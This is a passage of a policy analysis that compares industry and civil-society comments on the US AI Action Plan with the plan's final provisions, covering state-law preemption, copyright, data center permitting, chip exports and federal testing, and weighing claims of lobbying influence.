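Other companies wanted less regulation. According to Carvão and colleagues, IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory outside audits, and Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to punish people who misuse AI rather than regulate developers over speculative harms.

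The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, wanted much stronger safeguards against a different set of dangers. According to the Harvard study's summary, its submission lists harms that AI systems had already caused, including wrongful arrests, lost jobs, and loans denied or made more expensive. The coalition asked for legally enforceable bias audits and impact assessments. The tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google proposed might not catch these problems, because a model could pass every evaluation for biological weapons and still rank job applicants unfairly.

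### The Harvard study's comparison of industry and civil society

Carvão and colleagues read 45 submissions closely: 16 from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital investors, six from industry associations, three from companies outside technology, and 11 from universities, advocacy groups, professional bodies and think tanks. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, to sort all 10,068 responses by type of sender and assign each up to two of six "worldviews": accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk.

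In the close reading, industry submissions stressed competitiveness, infrastructure and light regulation, and rarely mentioned discrimination. Civil society groups asked for enforceable rights, public oversight and ways for injured people to get redress, and were more open to states experimenting with AI law. According to the same reading, both sides talk about safety but mean different things by it. Companies tend to treat it as a technical property that engineers can standardize and test, while civil society groups ask who is safe and who gets to decide.

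The study also found large differences within industry. It placed OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the accelerationists, and IBM and Microsoft among companies that said wider adoption depends on trust and documentation. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. Companies generally showed little interest in safety, with the exception of Anthropic.

The machine-sorted results are less useful for comparing industry with civil society. After discarding 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, the authors had 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 (97 percent) from "civil society". The model was instructed to put individuals, governments, non-technology companies and every trade association in that last group, so BSA and the US Chamber of Commerce count as civil society alongside the Leadership Conference.

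The worldview labels are also somewhat unreliable. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 85 percent of them, but two models can agree and both be wrong. The model was also instructed to label a comment "national security hawk" if it stressed American leadership in international competition. The RFI asked how to sustain American dominance in AI, so a commenter who merely echoed the question could have received that label.

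People chose whether to write, so the responses can't be the representative snapshot of American opinion that the paper calls them, but they do show how strongly some of those people felt. The model identified no valid second worldview in 463 of the civil society responses. Most of these respondents express deep distrust of AI, many call training on creative work theft, and some ask for AI development to stop.

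## How closely does the final plan match what industry asked for?

The plan matches industry's requests most closely on data center permits, and it contains nothing on copyright. On most other subjects, the White House accepted the general aim but left out the legal protection, money or numerical target that a company had also requested. The table lists those requests as partly met.

| Subject | Main requests | The plan's text | Result |
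|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Preemption (OpenAI, Google, Meta) | Less federal AI money for states with "burdensome" rules | Partly met |
| Copyright | Protection for training as fair use | Nothing | Absent |
| Permits | Faster approval of data centers | Exemptions from environmental review, and a wider fast track | Met |
| Electricity | A 50-gigawatt target, new transmission, public finance | Grid upgrades and new generation, with no target | Partly met |
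| Open-weight models | Federal support, no export controls on weights (Meta) | Support, but nothing on controlling weights | Partly met |
| Chip exports | Looser country limits (OpenAI, Google) or tighter ones (Anthropic) | Export promotion and stricter enforcement, with no decision on country limits | Partly met for both sides |
| Chip tracking | SIIA raised concerns | Possible use of location checks | Contradicted |
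| Federal testing | Voluntary, with liability protection (OpenAI), or required if evidence shows critical risks (Anthropic) | Testing "in partnership" with developers | Partly met |
| Federal purchasing | More buying, faster security approval | More buying, nothing on FedRAMP | Partly met |
| "Woke AI" | Few requests | Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts | Added by the White House |

### State AI laws

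OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted federal law to override state AI laws, but the White House proposed financial pressure instead. Under the plan, federal AI money should not go to "states with burdensome AI regulations", though states would remain free to pass "prudent laws". Agencies with discretionary AI funds would consider a state's AI rules and limit funding if those rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would also examine whether state AI laws interfere with its work.

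This provision is much weaker than preemption. If a state required safety tests for frontier models, developers would still have to run them, though the state might lose a grant. Dinesh's Georgetown University student paper in *Mapping the AI Ecosystem* therefore goes too far in saying that the provision functionally enacts preemption. Tech Policy Press's description, "a soft moratorium", is more accurate, but even that depends on how much money is at stake, and IAPP found it unclear whether the provision would apply to any existing program.

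In his launch speech, President Trump went further, calling for "one common-sense federal standard that supersedes all states" (Spokane Public Radio, 2025). Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the plan, distinguished that call from the plan itself in a *Scaling Laws* podcast interview (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). He said the plan's provisions were aimed mainly at the most heavily regulatory state bills and had nothing to do with laws on matters such as deepfakes. Speaking for himself as he left government, he also said companies shouldn't get preemption and a liability shield just for publishing documents about their models.

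The conflict with the states continues in late 2026. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but states have kept regulating. The trade group SIIA urged New York's governor in July 2025 to veto the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of frontier models, according to its *Monthly Policy Newsletter* (2025). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

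### Copyright

The word "copyright" doesn't appear in the plan, and its only mention of intellectual property concerns security risks to AI companies. In the plan's text, the White House therefore gave neither developers nor publishers what they had asked for.

Trump sided with the developers in his speech, though. According to the transcript in IPI's *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)*, he said that paying for every book or article a model learns from is "not doable" and that "China's not doing it", but added that nobody may "copy or plagiarize an article". OpenAI had made the same argument about China, and Google had complained about negotiating with rights holders, which Trump also described as too complex. The speech did not change the law, and none of the three companion orders deals with copyright, although Meta had wanted an executive order on fair use.

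The plan more closely matches OpenAI's related request for more government data. It recommends secure computing environments for work with restricted federal data and an online portal to help people find that data.

Courts are still working out when AI training is fair use. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

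### Permits and electricity

The plan recommends new "Categorical Exclusions" under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. Projects in an excluded category skip the detailed study. OpenAI had asked for categorical exclusions, as Dinesh points out. The plan would also put all eligible data centers and their power projects through FAST-41, a coordinated federal permitting process, and make federal land available for construction.

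Dinesh also credits Meta with two successes: a nationwide permit for data centers and simpler permitting under section 404 of the Clean Water Act. These are a single item in the plan, and the government commits only to "explore the need" for such a permit.

The plan is less specific about electricity. It recommends keeping power plants from closing too early, upgrading lines along existing routes, and connecting reliable new sources such as geothermal and nuclear. It sets no target like Anthropic's 50 gigawatts and doesn't specifically call for new transmission lines, which all three developers wanted. It also omits OpenAI's proposed tax credits and loans for AI infrastructure. It lists the Defense Production Act as one way to fund manufacturing technology, whereas OpenAI had suggested using it to get equipment to data centers faster.

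### Open-weight models

Meta got a clear endorsement of open models, with fairly modest measures attached. The plan calls for "a supportive environment for open models" and leaves developers to decide whether to release their models openly. It recommends making it easier for startups and academics to buy computing power, and having the Commerce Department encourage small businesses to adopt open models. It does not include the export controls on model weights that Anthropic proposed, but it also does not grant Meta's request to rule them out.

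Dinesh says no other top AI company discussed open models, and infers that Meta heavily influenced the plan's section on them. But OpenAI did discuss them, and IBM and the AI Alliance argued for them. SIIA also lists them among the causes it has "long advocated for". Meta may still have had the most influence, but its submission alone can't show that.

### Chip exports

The White House tried both to promote exports and to tighten enforcement. Under the plan, the Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to offer complete packages of American chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It would also add controls on components of chipmaking equipment, watch more closely for smuggling, and explore ways to verify where advanced chips are located.

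The stricter enforcement addresses Anthropic's concern about smuggling, but the plan omits the company's specific proposals, such as a lower threshold for reviewing orders and limits on the H20 chip. The plan also doesn't mention the AI Diffusion Rule, though OpenAI and Google had criticized it. According to SIIA, the Commerce Department was still revising the rule in July.

Dinesh treats this as the main case in which the administration overrode industry. That seems doubtful. Google wanted looser limits on countries, but it also wanted the government to catch smugglers, and the plan left the country limits undecided. Location checks are a clearer conflict, because SIIA published a post that same month criticizing a bill that would require tracking mechanisms in chips.

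The government has since extended export controls to remote use of chips. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Testing, purchasing and "woke AI"

Anthropic had asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute. The government kept the office but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the plan makes it the lead agency for testing frontier models for national security risks. Developers would work with CAISI as partners, but the plan doesn't require them to take part, even if evidence of serious danger emerges. It also doesn't offer the liability protection OpenAI wanted in return for cooperating, or include Google's request that other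 countries accept American test results.

The plan comes closer to Anthropic's security requests. It recommends technical standards for high-security data centers, more classified computing, and government help for developers in protecting their work from hackers and insiders. But the data center standards are for military and intelligence use, whereas Anthropic asked for standards covering AI computing clusters generally.

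On purchasing, the plan would require agencies, as far as practicable, to give frontier language models to every employee whose work could benefit. A shared "procurement toolbox" would let agencies choose among several models. But the plan doesn't mention the restrictive software licensing that Google complained about or FedRAMP, the slow security approval process central to OpenAI's request.

The White House also attached a condition to these sales that the main submissions hadn't requested. Agencies would contract only with developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The plan doesn't explain how an agency would measure this. Under the plan, NIST would also remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. IAPP found that only a few organizations had made "woke AI" a priority in their comments,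 while many had supported the NIST guide. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights had wanted enforceable bias audits, so the plan moved away from what civil rights groups asked for on this subject.

### Who claims credit for the text

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2025 Annual Report* makes the most direct claim of influence. It says the Chamber pursued a 10-year ban on state AI laws, which passed the House but didn't become law, and then "successfully advocated" for a provision to consider state AI rules in federal funding decisions. The claim is plausible, since the Chamber had worked on the issue all year. But the report gives no dates, meetings or drafts, and the Chamber has an obvious reason to tell its dues-paying members that its lobbying worked.

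The software trade groups claim less. SIIA lists 15 actions in the plan that it had long supported. Some are specific, such as formalizing a council of the agencies' chief AI officers. Others, such as "promoting strong cybersecurity", would appear in almost any government AI plan.

BSA's *White House AI Action Plan Helps Further AI Adoption* (2025), a statement issued on launch day, said the plan "advances key BSA recommendations" on AI talent. In August BSA published a table comparing its own AI agenda with the plan in eight areas. It had released that agenda only days before the plan, so the agenda itself could hardly have shaped the text, although BSA said the agenda built on advice given during the drafting. The table is also generous in what it treats as comparable, with one row pairing BSA's call for a national privacy framework with the plan's support for coordination between agencies.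 BSA acknowledged that it still wanted federal AI and privacy laws and "a more calibrated approach on export controls".

The Associated Press reported in Fortune (2025) that the plan "embraces many of the ideas" of technology lobbyists and of investors who had backed Trump. According to NOTUS, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the White House had designed the plan with input from the private sector. Neither report links a particular industry request to a particular passage in the plan.

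### Two studies of the match

IAPP compared the plan with the 755 comments from organizations. It found that the plan reflected three common themes: AI education and job training, data centers and energy, and cooperation between government and the private sector. Three other common requests were missing: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI.

IAPP classified the pressure on state laws as a new idea from the administration, while the Chamber claims it as a win. Both could be right, because preemption mattered greatly to several large companies but may have been uncommon among 755 organizations that included universities and nonprofits. Readers can't check how common it was because IAPP doesn't say how many comments raised each theme. The comparison also doesn't separate industry's requests from others', since it treats one from Carnegie Mellon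 University and one from Amazon as part of the same trend.

Dinesh looked more directly at companies. He compared the plan's final text with the priorities in 36 comments that AI companies had sent to federal agencies, including seven on the Action Plan. He concluded that companies had "successfully advocated for several advantageous provisions". He discussed five of the plan's 30 policy goals and found that four resembled what companies had requested. His comparison can't produce a success rate because he didn't list every request and count how many failed.

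The paper's main argument for influence also has a legal problem. Dinesh writes that the similarities "should not be attributed to coincidence" because the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider comments. But that duty applies to rulemaking, and the plan is an advisory document. Even in rulemaking, an agency can consider a comment and reject it.

His better argument is that some of the matches are very specific. If a company proposes an unusual measure and the same measure appears in the plan, coincidence is less likely. Meta's proposal for a nationwide data center permit is perhaps the best example. Categorical exclusions are weaker evidence, because agencies already use them and any permitting specialist might have suggested more. The plan omits most of the most distinctive proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic, including a National Transmission Highway Act, a 50-gigawatt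 target and a special approval path for vendors with top-20 models.

### Other explanations for the similarities

The administration already held many of these views. The plan cites Trump's January 2025 orders declaring an energy emergency and demanding deregulation, both signed before the White House asked for comments. It also quotes a February speech in which Vice President Vance attacked "onerous regulation" of AI. Companies could have shaped their submissions to fit the orders and the speech, in which case the White House influenced the companies. But earlier lobbying might have shaped the January orders. SIIA, for example, sent its recommendations to the transition team in 2024.

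Ball's account of the drafting also suggests that the submissions could have had only limited influence. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said that most of the research he used was done before he joined the White House, and that by late April the draft was about 75 percent similar to the final version. So someone who first raised an idea in May or June was probably too late to change the overall design. The details could still change, because Ball then spent about two and a half months negotiating the wording with agencies. He doesn't say whether the state funding provision was added before or during those negotiations.

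Still, he told Statecraft that many of the comments were "very helpful" and that a few were extremely useful, particularly specific ones about power for data centers. This is the best evidence that submissions affected the plan, though he didn't name the senders or the passages they changed. He told Frazier and colleagues that the drafters had turned down many great ideas from the public to keep the plan short and focused. A request missing from the plan may therefore have been left out for lack of space.

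Industry's views could also have reached the White House through its hires. Michael Kratsios, who ran OSTP, had been a managing director at the AI company Scale AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump's New AI Plan Leans Heavily on Silicon Valley Industry Ideas* (2025). Sarah Myers West, a critic of the plan, told Tech Policy Press that the administration had brought the industry "right into the heart of the White House". If she is right, lobbying reports would miss much of the influence, because companies don't need to lobby officials who already agree with them. Ball moved the other way, joining OpenAI in July 2026 to work on frontier AI policy, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. His taking the job a year later doesn't show that OpenAI shaped the plan, and most of OpenAI's distinctive requests had failed.

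Organizations outside the industry also asked for some of the same things. Carnegie Mellon wanted AI education spread across school and university subjects, according to IAPP. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that publishes Statecraft, had argued for building data centers on federal land, which the plan also recommends. The White House may have adopted such ideas because it thought they were good policy, which is roughly how supporters see the plan. The Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'* praises the administration's willingness to cut red tape but warns that the permitting order's effect on construction is unclear. Critics can fairly reply that many organizations also asked for safeguards on high-risk uses, and the plan contains almost none.
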